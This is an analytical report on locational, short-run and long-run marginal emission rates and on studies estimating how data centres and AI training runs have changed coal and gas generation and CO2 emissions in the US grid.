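Here eᵢ is the emission rate of plant i, and dgᵢ / dDₙ is the change in its output per extra megawatt-hour of demand at node n. *Is Locational Marginal Price All You Need for Locational Marginal Emission?* (2024) explains that the same formula gives the local electricity price if running costs replace emission rates. An analyst can calculate a node's marginal emission rate by raising demand there and solving the dispatch model again, or derive the rates for all nodes at once from the mathematical conditions that the cheapest dispatch satisfies.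 Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues used the second approach on a 240-node network, and it took less than a second on a laptop for each hour of grid operation.

A grid with two nodes shows why location matters. North has 100 MW of demand and wind farms that could generate 400 MW. South has 200 MW of demand and gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The line between them can carry 150 MW. Wind supplies all of North's demand and 150 MW of South's, gas supplies South's other 50 MW, and 150 MW of available wind power goes unused. If demand at North rises by one megawatt-hour, wind supplies it and emissions don't change. If demand at South rises by the same amount, gas has to supply it because the line is full, which adds 0.4 tonnes. The average rate for the whole grid is about 0.07 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so using it would overstate the added emissions at North and understate them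 at South.

If the line can instead carry 250 MW, wind meets all demand and the marginal rate at South falls to zero. But the line has room for only 50 MW more, so a new 100 MW data centre at South would draw half of its power from gas.

| | Line carries 150 MW | Line carries 250 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal rate at North (t/MWh) | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal rate at South (t/MWh) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Emissions added by 100 MW at North (t/hour) | 0 | 0 |
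| Emissions added by 100 MW at South (t/hour) | 40 | 20 |

With the larger line, multiplying South's marginal rate by 100 MW would predict no added emissions, but the true figure is 20 tonnes an hour. A locational rate holds only while the same lines are full and the same plants can still adjust their output. *Contributions of Individual Generators to Nodal Carbon Emissions* (2023) notes that the rate is exact within those limits, and *Congestion Structure and Exceedance Bounds for Locational Marginal Emissions* (2026) cites evidence that the limits can be narrow. The 2026 paper also proves that if k lines are full, the rates at all nodes are combinations of at most k + 1 independent numbers. The two-node grid has two different rates in the first case, where one line is full, and only one rate in the second, where no line is full.

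On larger networks, electricity spreads over every available route, so the operator may have to turn one plant up and another down to serve a single new user without overloading a line. The changes in output still add up to one megawatt-hour, but total emissions can fall. If gas output rises by 2 megawatt-hours and coal output falls by 1, emissions change by 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 tonnes. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Market-Clearing-based Sensitivity Model for Locational Marginal and Average Carbon Emission*, likewise describe nodes where emissions fall as load rises. The marginal rate can also be higher than the coal plant's own rate, for example if coal output rises by 1.3 megawatt-hours and wind output falls by 0.3.

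These odd values may apply to only a few megawatts. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) calculates the effect of a 1,000 MW increase or decrease in a data centre's load on the PJM fleet, and finds that the marginal rate gives an inaccurate estimate of that effect in 60% to 83% of hours. It treats increases and decreases separately because they can involve different plants. For example, if South's demand exactly filled the 250 MW line, one more megawatt-hour would come from gas, while one fewer would only reduce wind output.

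Cote and Sun found much smaller errors for smaller loads in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025). They simulated a year of operation on a 1,493-node model of the western North American grid. In one test, repeated 1,000 times, they added a constant 200 MW load at a random node and hour and solved the dispatch again. The total increase in emissions was 114% of what the locational rates had predicted. In other tests, simulated data centres moved up to a fifth of their load to other hours or places, and the reduction in emissions was 86% to 92% of the predicted amount. Earlier work on smaller networks found larger errors, which Cote and Sun attributed to network size. The 114% is a total, so overestimates and underestimates at individual sites may have cancelled out.

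Because the rates and the test results come from the same simulated grid, this is a test of the arithmetic, and a good result could still go with a poor model. Some of the simulated grid's totals look wrong. Its 86.6 gigawatts of gas plants generate about 42 TWh a year, a capacity factor of under 6%, which is far too low for a real gas fleet. Its hydropower plants run at 81%. The model solves each hour separately, and its published constraints don't limit how much water the dams can use over the year. This could explain a good part of the very low average marginal rate it gives for the Pacific Northwest and Montana, 0.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour, against 0.71 in the states just inland. (Meta, which builds data centres, partly funded the study, and Meta staff commented on it.)

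WattTime treats hydropower differently. In *Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates*, it argues that extra demand in Sweden leaves less hydropower to export, so coal or gas plants in neighbouring countries make up the difference. For Quebec and British Columbia, it blends the marginal rates of the regions that buy their power (*Methodology + Validation*). This seems more accurate for a steady load, since water used to generate a data centre's electricity can't generate electricity for anyone else. A developer comparing sites near large dams could therefore get a rate near zero from one method and a rate near that of gas from the other.

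### Can anyone check a marginal rate?

Electricity Maps and WattTime, two leading suppliers of grid data, disagree about whether marginal rates can be validated, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. Electricity Maps sells data on average emissions. It stopped offering marginal data in 2024, according to *From power markets to reality* (Corradi, 2025), or in 2025, according to the company's *About marginal emissions* page. WattTime sells marginal data, and in 2025 it helped launch VERACI-T, a working group on validating such data. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which provided initial funding for the group, are large electricity users with a stake in how companies count emissions.

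Corradi mainly argues that the single marginal plant exists only in market models. When a data centre increases its load, its supplier has probably expected this and bought power in advance, perhaps through a mix of a long-term contract, day-ahead purchases and same-day purchases. Each purchase may involve a different plant. For sudden changes, the grid operator calls on reserves such as batteries, under complicated rules that aren't public. In many markets the bids are anonymous, so outsiders can't see which plant set the price. 50Hertz, which operates part of the German grid, told Electricity Maps that measuring marginal rates is "extremely challenging or almost impossible". PJM publishes marginal rates but doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

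A marginal emissions rate doesn't have to be tied to a single plant, because the locational formula adds up the changes at all plants. If 30% of a data centre's extra power comes from coal plants that emit 1.0 tonnes of CO2 per MWh and 70% from gas plants that emit 0.4, the marginal rate is 0.58 tonnes per MWh, whichever market each plant sold through. Estimating those shares is harder than calculating the rate from them.

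The disagreement between data sources is stronger evidence for Electricity Maps' position. Lavalley, in *The challenges of validating marginal signals*, compared four sets of marginal rates for PJM in the first half of January 2024. One was PJM's published rate, and another came from the data company Singularity, which works from PJM's public list of marginal fuels. The table shows what three of them would have implied for a user who moved one megawatt-hour of demand from 3 am to 5 pm on 1 January.

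| Source of the rate | 3 am (t/MWh) | 5 pm (t/MWh) | Change in emissions (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.86 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| Singularity | 0.43 | 0.615 | +0.185 |
| WattTime | within 2% of 5 pm | within 2% of 3 am | about 0 |

Four days later, at 10 am, the four estimates ranged from about −1.0 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour, according to Corradi. (The post prints grams per megawatt-hour, which must be a slip for grams per kilowatt-hour.)

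The figures differ partly because the sources estimate different things. PJM's rate applies to a very small load when particular transmission lines are full. Staff at grid operators told WattTime that extreme values in the operators' models were probably correct, but only for tiny amounts of load. WattTime's rate is for a whole region and a change of several hundred megawatts. The sample is also narrow, covering fifteen winter days on one grid, chosen by a company that had left the marginal-emissions business. Even so, a buyer of the data would have had no way to tell which figure to use. At most one of the estimates can have been close to right for that move, though the disagreement doesn't show that all of them were wrong.

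WattTime accepts that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but argues that random assignment can still reveal the average effect, as it does in drug trials, where no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. Someone who controls many devices could switch them on at random times and measure the average change in emissions. Failing that, analysts can look for changes in demand that are unrelated to conditions on the grid. WattTime's example is half-time in British football matches, when viewers put the kettle on at the same time. Errors in operators' demand forecasts can serve the same purpose.

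The claim that validation is impossible is therefore wrong for averages. A hundred similar half-times can show the typical response in such conditions, but not which plants responded at 3 am on 1 January, so 50Hertz is right that nobody can confirm a single hour's rate afterwards. That is a serious weakness for someone who moves load from hour to hour. It matters less for a data centre that runs all year, because errors in individual hours can cancel out if the estimates aren't biased in one direction.

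WattTime wrote in 2022 that random trials might start that year, but VERACI-T still listed them as future work when it launched in March 2025. By then, it had submitted three papers for peer review, two of which used unexpected changes in demand to test marginal data.

Electricity Maps recommends average rates based on tracing power flows, partly because anyone can check them against measured generation. This makes them suitable for allocating past emissions, but Corradi also recommends them for real-time decisions to reduce emissions. WattTime objects that average rates don't measure impact. *How Well Do Emission Factors Approximate Emission Changes from Electricity System Models?* (Elenes et al., 2022) supports this objection, though it tested the rates against a dispatch model rather than a real grid. Average rates and hourly marginal rates estimated from demand data did poorly at reproducing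 the model's emission changes when demand shifted, while rates based on thermal plants or on small added loads did well under many conditions.

They also found that annual averages of the better marginal rates worked about as well as hourly values. If that holds on real grids, a data centre with a steady load may not need the hourly values, which are where data suppliers disagree most.

Imports remain a large source of error in all of these methods. Electricity Maps found that a slight change in how its model handled power flows shifted the estimated marginal mix from mostly coal to mostly hydropower. As in the Swedish case, the analyst has to decide how far to follow effects across borders. The methods also have to account for curtailment, when wind or solar farms hold back surplus output. WattTime does this with a separate model trained on past curtailment records. Where such records are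 missing, it uses patterns from similar grids and rates the results as medium or low quality.

Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, propose dropping the marginal rate and having grid operators publish the amount of surplus power instead. They argue that a rate of zero does not show whether the grid can spare 5 MW or 500 MW. WattTime makes almost the same point about wind farms. Wiesner and Kao add that coal plants can also cause a surplus, since they take hours to reduce their output, and that a marginal rate would wrongly discourage demand then. This second criticism seems to apply only to the shortcut of using the marginal plant's emission rate. If a coal plant is going to burn the same fuel anyway, extra demand adds no emissions, and a marginal rate calculated as a change in emissions would be zero. Surplus figures would help data centres time flexible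 computing, but a data centre that runs around the clock also needs an estimate for the hours without a surplus.

None of the tests so far involves a large, permanent load. A surge in kettle use lasts a few minutes and a demand forecast error lasts perhaps a few hours, so the plants that respond are those that can change output quickly. Suppliers know about a 500 MW data centre long before it opens and can schedule slower plants, including coal, to serve it. Testing a marginal rate for such a load would require tracking individual plants' output for months after large sites connect, and separating the effect of those sites from changes in weather, fuel prices and other demand.

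## How existing plants have responded to data centres so far

Data centres already use almost 5% of US electricity, so their effect on power plants should be large. The effect is hard to measure because operators rarely publish how much power a site draws, and plants also respond to fuel prices, weather and demand from other users. Researchers have simulated the grid without data centres, and have also looked for changes in the recorded output of plants near AI sites.

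### A simulated grid without data centres

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of CO2 a month by 2025. (EPA's monitors record short tons. If the paper didn't convert them, the range is 4.5 to 14.5 million tonnes.)

The estimate comes from a dispatch model of 3,368 coal, gas and oil units in the lower 48 states. Each unit has its own emission rate and running cost, which is made up of fuel, maintenance and pollution permits. The model lowers each unit's capacity to allow for planned maintenance and switches units off at random to simulate breakdowns. For each EPA grid subregion and every hour from January 2021 to September 2025, it finds the cheapest way to generate as much electricity as the subregion's fossil plants actually did. Kay and colleagues then subtract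 the data centres' load, solve the model again, and take the difference in emissions as their estimate.

Nobody outside the companies knows the size of that load. The team took capacity figures for about 67% of sites from a commercial tracker and estimated the rest from each site's age and other features. They then tried four scenarios. In the highest, every data centre runs at full capacity in every hour, a case they call highly unlikely. Two mid-range scenarios use utilisation rates reported by the industry, one with the load spread evenly over the day and the other with it concentrated in business hours. The lowest halves the mid-range load.

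The range of 5 to 16 million tons therefore reflects different guesses about utilisation and does not account for other errors in the model. Since the lowest scenario has half the mid-range load, the mid-range figure should be near 10 million tons a month, or 120 million a year. Dividing that by the 192 TWh that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates for 2024 gives about 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour. Data centres used more electricity in 2025, so the rate was probably closer to 0.5. That rate is reasonable for a mix of gas and coal and well above the national average of 0.37 tonnes. These totals cover all data centres. If AI accounts for 15% to 25% of their electricity, as EPRI estimates, its share of the mid-range figure is about 1.5 to 2.5 million tons a month.

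Kay and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026 and left the emissions estimates for 2021 to 2025 unchanged.

### What the model assumes

The model subtracts the data centres' load from fossil generation alone and keeps wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower output at recorded levels, so fossil plants meet all of the extra demand by assumption. The model can estimate which fossil plants respond, but it can't test whether other kinds of plants respond too.

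The assumption is probably close to the truth in most hours. It fails when wind or solar farms are holding back output that could supply the data centres, and the model then counts emissions that don't occur.

The same assumption undermines the paper's conclusion that data centres have grown faster than new renewable capacity. Kay and colleagues infer this from the steady rise in added emissions from 2021 to 2025. But in their model a larger load always means more fossil generation, however many wind and solar farms open, so modelled emissions would have risen even if renewable capacity had grown twice as fast as data centres.

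Trade between regions is also fixed, so plants in the data centre's own subregion have to supply all of its power. This matters most for the subregion covering Virginia and the Carolinas, which has 39% of the data-centre load in the business-hours scenario for 2024 and 2025. In reality, some of the extra power for northern Virginia comes from plants in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and say the emissions estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which fuels the neighbouring plants burn.

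Removing every data centre at once in a simulation also ignores how their demand has affected which power plants exist. Some data centres are decades old, and utilities have built and closed plants with their demand in mind. Technology companies have also signed contracts that helped to finance wind and solar farms. The simulated country without data centres keeps the same plants, so the comparison applies a short-run method to a load that has lasted for years. It is a better estimate of what would happen if all data centres switched off tomorrow than of what their growth has caused.

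The simulation fits real plants moderately well. For individual units, the correlation between simulated and recorded output is 0.63 by the hour and 0.86 by the year. Kay and colleagues attribute much of the hourly mismatch to the random outages. The model also leaves out start-up costs, limits on how fast plants can change output, and full power lines within a subregion, all of which affect how much coal plants run. Even a good match would validate only the simulation with data centres, since there are no records of the grid without them.

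### Where coal responds and where gas does

In the simulation, gas plants supply almost all of the extra power in New England and California, while coal plants supply a large share in much of the upper Midwest. Florida and the Southwest are near the gas end of the ranking, Kansas and the Ohio valley near the coal end, and Virginia and the Carolinas near the middle.

A single site with a steady 100 MW load adds about 876,000 tonnes of CO2 a year if coal plants supply it, two and a half times as much as if gas plants do. The regional split is probably the most useful part of the study for emissions, because it depends on the relative costs of nearby plants, for which there are good data, and much less on how heavily operators use their data centres.

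Kay and colleagues also calculated where data centres would run if the only aim were to minimise power plants' running costs, with no limits on transmission. Texas would have 49% of the load instead of 12%, and the share of Virginia and the Carolinas would fall from 39% to under 1%. The upper Midwest would be one of four regions that together take more than three quarters of the load. Kay and colleagues don't report emissions for this arrangement, but coal meets much of the extra load in the upper Midwest, so siting data centres to minimise running costs may not give the lowest emissions.

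For 2028, the paper projects more than 20 million added tons a month in the mid-range scenarios and 45 to 50 million if developers finish every announced site and run it at full capacity. The projection includes power plants that companies have already announced, but no others built in response to the data centres' demand.

### Google's training runs and nearby coal plants

In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Choi (2026) searched EPA's hourly plant records for evidence that real plants had changed their output, which a simulation can't provide. He studied the periods when Google was probably training three language models: GLaM and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma, from November 2021 to February 2022, and Gemini 1.0 in Council Bluffs, Iowa, from May to August 2023.

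Choi first had to identify the plants electrically close to each data centre. Data on the power flowing over each line would have been ideal, but the federal energy regulator denied his request for it, so he used electricity prices. When a line is full, prices on either side of it diverge, so two places whose prices respond to full lines in the same way are probably close together on the network. Choi scored this similarity from −1 to 1. He treated plants scoring at least 0.67 as near the data centre and used those scoring between −0.1 and 0.1 for comparison. That left two nearby coal plants in Oklahoma and three in Iowa.

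He then applied a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It combines the distant plants, with a weight for each, into an artificial comparison plant whose past emissions followed the same trend as those of the nearby plants. The estimated effect is

(nearby − comparison) during training − (nearby − comparison) before training

Suppose the nearby plants average 300 kilotonnes (thousand tonnes) of CO2 in a month of training and the comparison plant emits 200. If the gap was 20 before training and is now 100, the estimated effect is 80 kilotonnes per plant. The method removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a national change in coal prices, but not those that affect only the nearby plants during the training, such as a local outage or a new coal contract.

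Choi estimates that emissions rose by 114 to 151 kilotonnes per plant per month in Oklahoma and by 105 to 160 in Iowa. He puts the total at 0.8 to 1.6 million tonnes. The lower figure includes only Oklahoma, where the increases in three of the four months were statistically significant at the 5% level. The higher figure adds two months in Iowa in which the increases were significant only at the 10% level. Gas plants changed much less.

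### Could the training runs have used that much power?

The published figures for PaLM allow a direct check. According to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), which quotes Google's PaLM paper, the company trained the model on 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, with a measured power of 378.5 watts per chip. The energy used was therefore

(6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336) × 378.5 W ≈ 3,200 MWh

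Adding 10% for cooling and other overheads gives about 3,500 MWh. Google's GLaM paper reports another 456 MWh, for a total of about 4,000 MWh. If coal plants had supplied all of this electricity, at 1.0 tonne of CO2 per MWh, the two models would have added about 4,000 tonnes. Choi's estimate for Oklahoma is 788,000 tonnes, almost 200 times as much.

The next table shows how much steady extra load would produce the increases that Choi found, again assuming that coal supplied all of it.

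| Month | Extra CO2 from nearby coal plants (kilotonnes) | Steady load needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021, Oklahoma | 302 | 419 |
| January 2022, Oklahoma | 227 | 305 |
| February 2022, Oklahoma | 259 | 386 |
| June 2023, Iowa | 315 | 437 |
| July 2023, Iowa | 479 | 644 |

PaLM's training drew about 2.6 MW at its peak, including cooling. Failed runs and other experiments would add to that, but not nearly enough to reach 300 MW. According to Choi, the whole Oklahoma cluster has 9,000 chips, which would draw about 3.4 MW before cooling, so even ten such clusters would fall far short. Choi considers 100 to 300 MW plausible for the entire Council Bluffs site in Iowa, but the increase he attributes to one training run would have needed at least 437 MW on top of the site's normal load.

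Google's low emission rates don't explain the gap either. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) quotes 240.5 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for training PaLM, and *Astronomia ex machina* gives about 270. Both figures are based on a rate of about 0.07 to 0.08 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At the rate for coal, PaLM's footprint would be about 3,500 tonnes, still far below Choi's estimate.

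The sites and dates are uncertain too. The Oklahoma site is fairly well supported for PaLM, since Google announced a very large cluster of the type of chip used to train PaLM there in May 2022. Choi inferred the dates from when Google published the models. PaLM's reported training hours come to 64 days, about half of his four-month window. For Gemini, he infers the site partly from the Iowa data centre's high water use. He also writes that Gemini's training probably began in January 2023, yet counts January to April 2023 as part of the period before training.

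So the attribution isn't plausible at anything near the size he reports. Coal plants may well have supplied part of PaLM's electricity, but 2.6 MW is less than 0.2% of the two nearby plants' combined capacity, far too little to detect in monthly records. If the measured increases are real, most of them must have another cause.

Gas prices may well have biased Choi's Oklahoma estimate. The US benchmark price averaged about $2 per million British thermal units in 2020, part of Choi's comparison period, and was roughly $4 to $5 in the winter of PaLM's training. Coal plants run more when gas is expensive, and Choi doesn't list the gas price among his control variables. The distant coal plants faced the same gas price, but plants with more spare capacity or cheaper coal would have responded more strongly. In Iowa, gas was much cheaper in mid-2023 than a year earlier, so a similar bias would arise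 only if the distant plants lost more output to gas than the nearby ones did.

The results also depend heavily on whether Choi measures emissions in tonnes or in logarithms, which measure proportional change. In tonnes, he finds significant increases in Oklahoma in November, January and February. In logarithms, only December is significant at the 5% level, with emissions up about 24-fold. With only two treated plants, one plant returning from a long shutdown could produce such a result.

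### AI model releases and nearby power plants

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) used a larger sample. It compared fossil generators within 20 miles of AI data centres with other generators, before and after 19 AI model releases. The records cover 2021 to 2023 and include 35.6 million generator-hours, about 900,000 of them from generators near AI data centres.

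Nearby generators produced an extra 6.33 MW two months before a model's release and an extra 5.20 MW two months after, increases of 2% to 3% on the average output of 218 MW. The researchers attribute the first increase to training and the second to people using the model. The total increase across nearby generators exceeded 500 GWh in some cases, more than 100 times the electricity used to train PaLM.

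The link between a model and a power plant is weaker in Golden and colleagues' study than in Choi's thesis. They usually don't know where a company trained or ran a model, so they assign each release to all of that company's AI data centres. They count Anthropic's models as running at Google's sites because of the two companies' cloud partnership. A generator 20 miles from a data centre also may not be the one that responds to its demand. If a plant 100 miles away supplies the extra power, the method treats it as a comparison plant and underestimates the response.

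The timing is also odd. Both estimates are measured against the month just before release, so the increases two months before and two months after release could simply mean that output was unusually low in that month, perhaps because of maintenance. Companies have no obvious reason to stop computing in the month before a release.

An increase before the event is normally a warning sign in this kind of study. The comparison works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the release, and an earlier gap suggests they were already diverging. Golden and colleagues attribute the gap to training. However, they also report no significant difference between the groups before release (p = 0.32), which is hard to reconcile with a training effect significant at the 0.1% level.

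The paper's other checks raise more doubts. The average effect is 74 MWh per generator-hour with only confirmed training locations and 63 with verified release dates. These figures are 10 to 14 times as large as the main result, though the paper describes them as somewhat weaker versions of it. For the Chicago-area price zone, the paper reports a price increase of 25% and a supply elasticity of 31.6, meaning that supply grows by 31.6% for each 1% rise in price. Under the paper's formula, these figures imply a demand increase of about 800%.

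Golden and colleagues try to separate demand from fuel costs by using gas prices and plant efficiency to predict electricity prices. This is valid only if gas prices affect a generator's output solely through the price of electricity. But a gas plant also runs less when its own fuel becomes more expensive, even if the price of electricity stays the same. The study may have found a real pattern near AI data centres, but its estimates are too inconsistent to use as a measure of added generation. It also measures fossil output rather than CO2, so estimating emissions would require knowing which fuel each responding generator burned.

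### Coal and gas generation in 2025

National generation data can be used without matching plants to data centres. According to the EIA, US coal generation rose by about 85 TWh (13%) in 2025 after years of decline, while gas generation fell by about 60 TWh (3%). Total generation grew by about 120 TWh, and new solar farms supplied much of the increase.

The rise in gas prices can explain this pattern, but data centres alone can't, because extra demand doesn't make gas plants run less. The US benchmark price rose from about $2.20 per million British thermal units in 2024 to about $3.50 in 2025, which moved many coal plants ahead of gas plants in the dispatch order. Kay and colleagues' cost data for 2025 are consistent with this. Coal units cost an average of $31 per megawatt-hour to run and gas units $47, though the gas average includes many small, expensive plants that rarely run.

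Data centres' electricity use also grew too little to account for the rise in US coal generation in 2025. Their US use rose by about 43 TWh that year, assuming it grew at a constant percentage rate from the Berkeley laboratory's figure of 192 TWh in 2024 to its forecast of 649 TWh in 2030. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, which is still less than the increase in US coal generation.

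Growth in data centres may have turned a fall in total fossil generation into a rise. Coal and gas generation together rose by about 25 TWh. Without the 43 TWh of growth in data-centre demand, and with the same wind and solar farms, it would have fallen by about 18 TWh. The same is true of any other group of users whose demand grew by more than 25 TWh, so this doesn't show that data centres in particular caused the rise.

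A cold start to 2025 also raised demand for electricity and gas for heating, which helped push up the gas price. Federal orders that postponed the closure of a few coal plants affected only a small part of the fleet that year.

If coal emits 1.0 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.4, replacing 60 TWh of gas generation with coal adds roughly 36 million tonnes. The other 25 TWh of extra coal generation adds about 25 million, for a total of about 61 million. At the 0.5 to 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour implied by the Dallas model, the year's growth in data centres would account for about 22 to 26 million tonnes of that, or roughly 40%. The rest would come from higher gas prices, the weather and growth in other demand, less what new wind and solar farms avoided.

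## New plants, delayed closures and long-run marginal emissions

Data centres built to run for decades will probably outlast some of the coal plants that increased their output in 2025. The data centres' emissions over those decades depend on which power plants companies build and which they keep open.

### How lasting demand changes which plants exist

A developer builds a power plant if it expects to earn back the cost of construction. An owner keeps an old plant open if the plant's income covers staff, repairs and other yearly costs. New demand can raise income for both kinds of plant by pushing up electricity prices and, in some regions, the separate payments that plants receive for being available when demand peaks.

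PJM sets those payments by auction. In 2024, the price rose from about $30 to $270 per megawatt per day. *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025) names data centres and cryptocurrency mines as the suspected main cause. A 500 MW coal plant whose full capacity counted in the auction would earn about $49 million a year at the higher price and $5.5 million at the lower one. That difference could easily decide whether an ageing plant closes.

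Wade and colleagues estimate that large new users connect to the grid within 18 to 24 months, while a new power plant takes three to five years to approve. A load that lasted only three to five years would have little effect on construction, but one that lasts 15 years or more will still be there when the new plants open.

### Calculating a long-run rate

Gagnon and Cole estimate the long-run marginal emission rate by running a capacity-expansion model twice. Such a model chooses which plants to build, keep and run at the lowest total cost. The first run uses expected US demand. The second adds 5% to demand in every hour from 2024 onward and changes nothing else. The rate is then

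[sum over years of (E₂ − E₁) / (1 + d)ᵗ] / [sum over years of (L₂ − L₁) / (1 + d)ᵗ]

where E₁ and E₂ are the emissions in the two runs, L₁ and L₂ are the electricity used, t is the number of years since the load began and d is a discount rate. If d is zero, the formula is just the added emissions divided by the added electricity. Gagnon and Cole use 3% over 20 years, which gives later emissions less weight.

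Suppose a data centre runs for 15 years. Existing plants supply it for the first three years at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, then new wind and solar farms bring the rate down to 0.2. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.26. If developers build gas plants instead, the later rate is 0.4 and the average is 0.42. A steady 100 MW load would add about 3.4 million tonnes over 15 years in the first case and 5.5 million in the second.

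| New supply | New plants respond after 3 years (t/MWh) | After 6 years (t/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wind and solar, at 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gas, at 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Discounting at 3% hardly matters here. It raises the 0.26 to 0.27 and leaves the 0.42 unchanged.

The example combines a short-run rate for the early years with a long-run rate for the rest. Gagnon and Cole suggest this combination for demand that planners did not expect, because in their model the fleet adapts as soon as the load arrives.

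For a load added across all hours, they calculated a long-run rate of 0.392 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a short-run rate of 0.756. They then modelled 31 patterns of added load and checked how well each kind of rate predicted the result. The typical error was 0.131 for the long-run rate, 0.201 for the average rate and 0.476 for the short-run rate. The short-run rate's error was still 0.376 when they took the rate from the projected future grid instead of the 2024 grid, so forecasting the grid isn't enough if the forecast leaves out the response to the new load.

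The average rate did fairly well by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. It wrongly included hydropower and nuclear plants in the supply for the new load, but it also underestimated the share of new wind and solar. The "true" emissions in the test came from the same model as the long-run rates, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model predicts what companies will really build.

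Using a long-run rate instead of a short-run one can change conclusions about policy. Holland and colleagues used a short-run rate of 0.591 to estimate the effect of more electric cars in the United States. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022) replied in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions* that long-run rates for the same cars were 0.286 to 0.336. They argued partly that 31 states require a share of electricity to be clean, so suppliers must obtain more clean power when demand rises.

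### What the Cambium rates include

Cambium, a public dataset from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), gives long-run marginal emission rates by region and hour. Two building standards, ASHRAE 189.1 and RESNET 301, use these rates, according to NREL. Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation*. One model chooses the plants for each modelled year, and a second simulates their hourly operation. The team runs both models with expected demand and again with 5% more (1% more for 2025). They then trace the added generation to the regions that use it, estimate which plants charged the batteries, and adjust for state clean-power rules and losses in local power lines.

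The user then fills in rates for the years between modelled ones and averages the rates over the life of the load. Cambium adds the load separately in each modelled year, whereas in Gagnon and Cole's original method the same added load persists for 20 years. According to Cambium's documentation, nobody has studied how accurate the lifetime averages from its rates are.

The rates are an uncertain guide for data centres, partly because Cambium spreads extra demand across the country in proportion to existing demand. The increase it models is 5% of US demand, or about 220 TWh, which is slightly more than all US data centres used in 2024. A few large campuses in northern Virginia would put much more strain on local lines and plants.

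Cambium also excludes any decrease in a technology's output from each hour's mix. Suppose demand in one hour rises by 100 MWh, new solar farms generate 150 MWh, and coal output falls by 50 MWh. The true change in emissions is −0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour of added demand, but Cambium's figure would be zero. Gagnon and colleagues reasonably exclude the decreases because the extra solar farms may exist to meet demand in other hours. But a data centre that runs in every hour causes all of these changes together, so excluding the decreases can overstate its emissions.

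The policy assumptions probably cause a larger error in the other direction. Cambium 2024 uses the laws and rules in place in August 2024. Its scenarios keep the clean-power tax credits of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate law, through 2050. They also include a federal rule on coal plants. The model doesn't let those plants install carbon capture, so the rule makes them close after 2032. EPA proposed repealing the coal rule in June 2025, and Congress cut back the wind and solar credits the next month. With fewer subsidies for wind and solar and no deadline for coal, the same extra demand would probably lead to higher emissions.

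### Rhodium's projection for 2030 and 2035

An April 2026 projection by Rhodium Group includes more recent policy and compares two paths for US data-centre demand. On the baseline path, data centres use 10% of US generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035. On the higher path, they use 14% and 18%. Rhodium ran both paths under three sets of market conditions. The low-emissions case has rapidly falling costs for clean technologies and fairly high fossil fuel prices, the high-emissions case has the opposite, and the third lies between them.

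In all three, existing gas and coal plants meet most of the extra demand in 2030, because shortages of gas turbines, queues for grid connections and slow permitting hold back new ones. By 2035, the outcome depends on the market. In the low-emissions case, solar and wind make up most of the new capacity, and the higher demand more than doubles solar additions compared with the baseline. In the high-emissions case, most of the new capacity burns gas, and the higher demand adds still more gas plants.

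| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power-sector emissions, baseline demand (million t) | 1,104–1,164 | 1,024–1,160 |
| Power-sector emissions, higher demand (million t) | 1,235–1,274 | 1,085–1,308 |
| Rough emissions per extra MWh (t) | 0.5–0.6 | 0.15–0.4 |

Emissions are in CO2-equivalent and are 6% to 13% higher in 2035 with the higher demand than with the baseline. The bottom row is a rough calculation that assumes total US generation on the baseline path grows by 2% a year from its 2025 level. On that assumption, the extra demand is about 230 TWh in 2030 and 395 TWh in 2035. If total generation grew faster, the rates would be somewhat lower.

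In 2030, the rate is close to the short-run rates for a mix of gas and coal. By 2035, it falls by about a third in the worst case and by more than two thirds in the best. A 2030 rate would therefore overstate a data centre's later emissions even if most of the new plants burned gas.

### Other projections and what they compare

Wade and colleagues arrive at a much larger effect. They project that growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining will raise US power-sector emissions by 30% in 2030, or about 275 million tonnes. (Carnegie Mellon University's summary describes emissions as "reaching" 275 million tonnes, but that has to be the increase, since the whole sector emits several times as much.)

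Most of the gap between Wade and colleagues' estimate and Rhodium's comes from their different baselines. Wade and colleagues compare growth with no growth at all, while Rhodium compares fast growth with slightly slower growth. Rhodium's 6% to 13% therefore leaves out the emissions from the slower growth in its baseline and doesn't measure the total effect of data centres.

NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) summarises a later journal article by the same team, which puts the increase in 2030 at up to 28%. This national figure is close to the one in the 2025 projection. In that projection, new power lines let Texas supply its data centres with more wind power, but in the 2026 version the state relies mainly on gas. Coal generation rises to serve northern Virginia in both versions.

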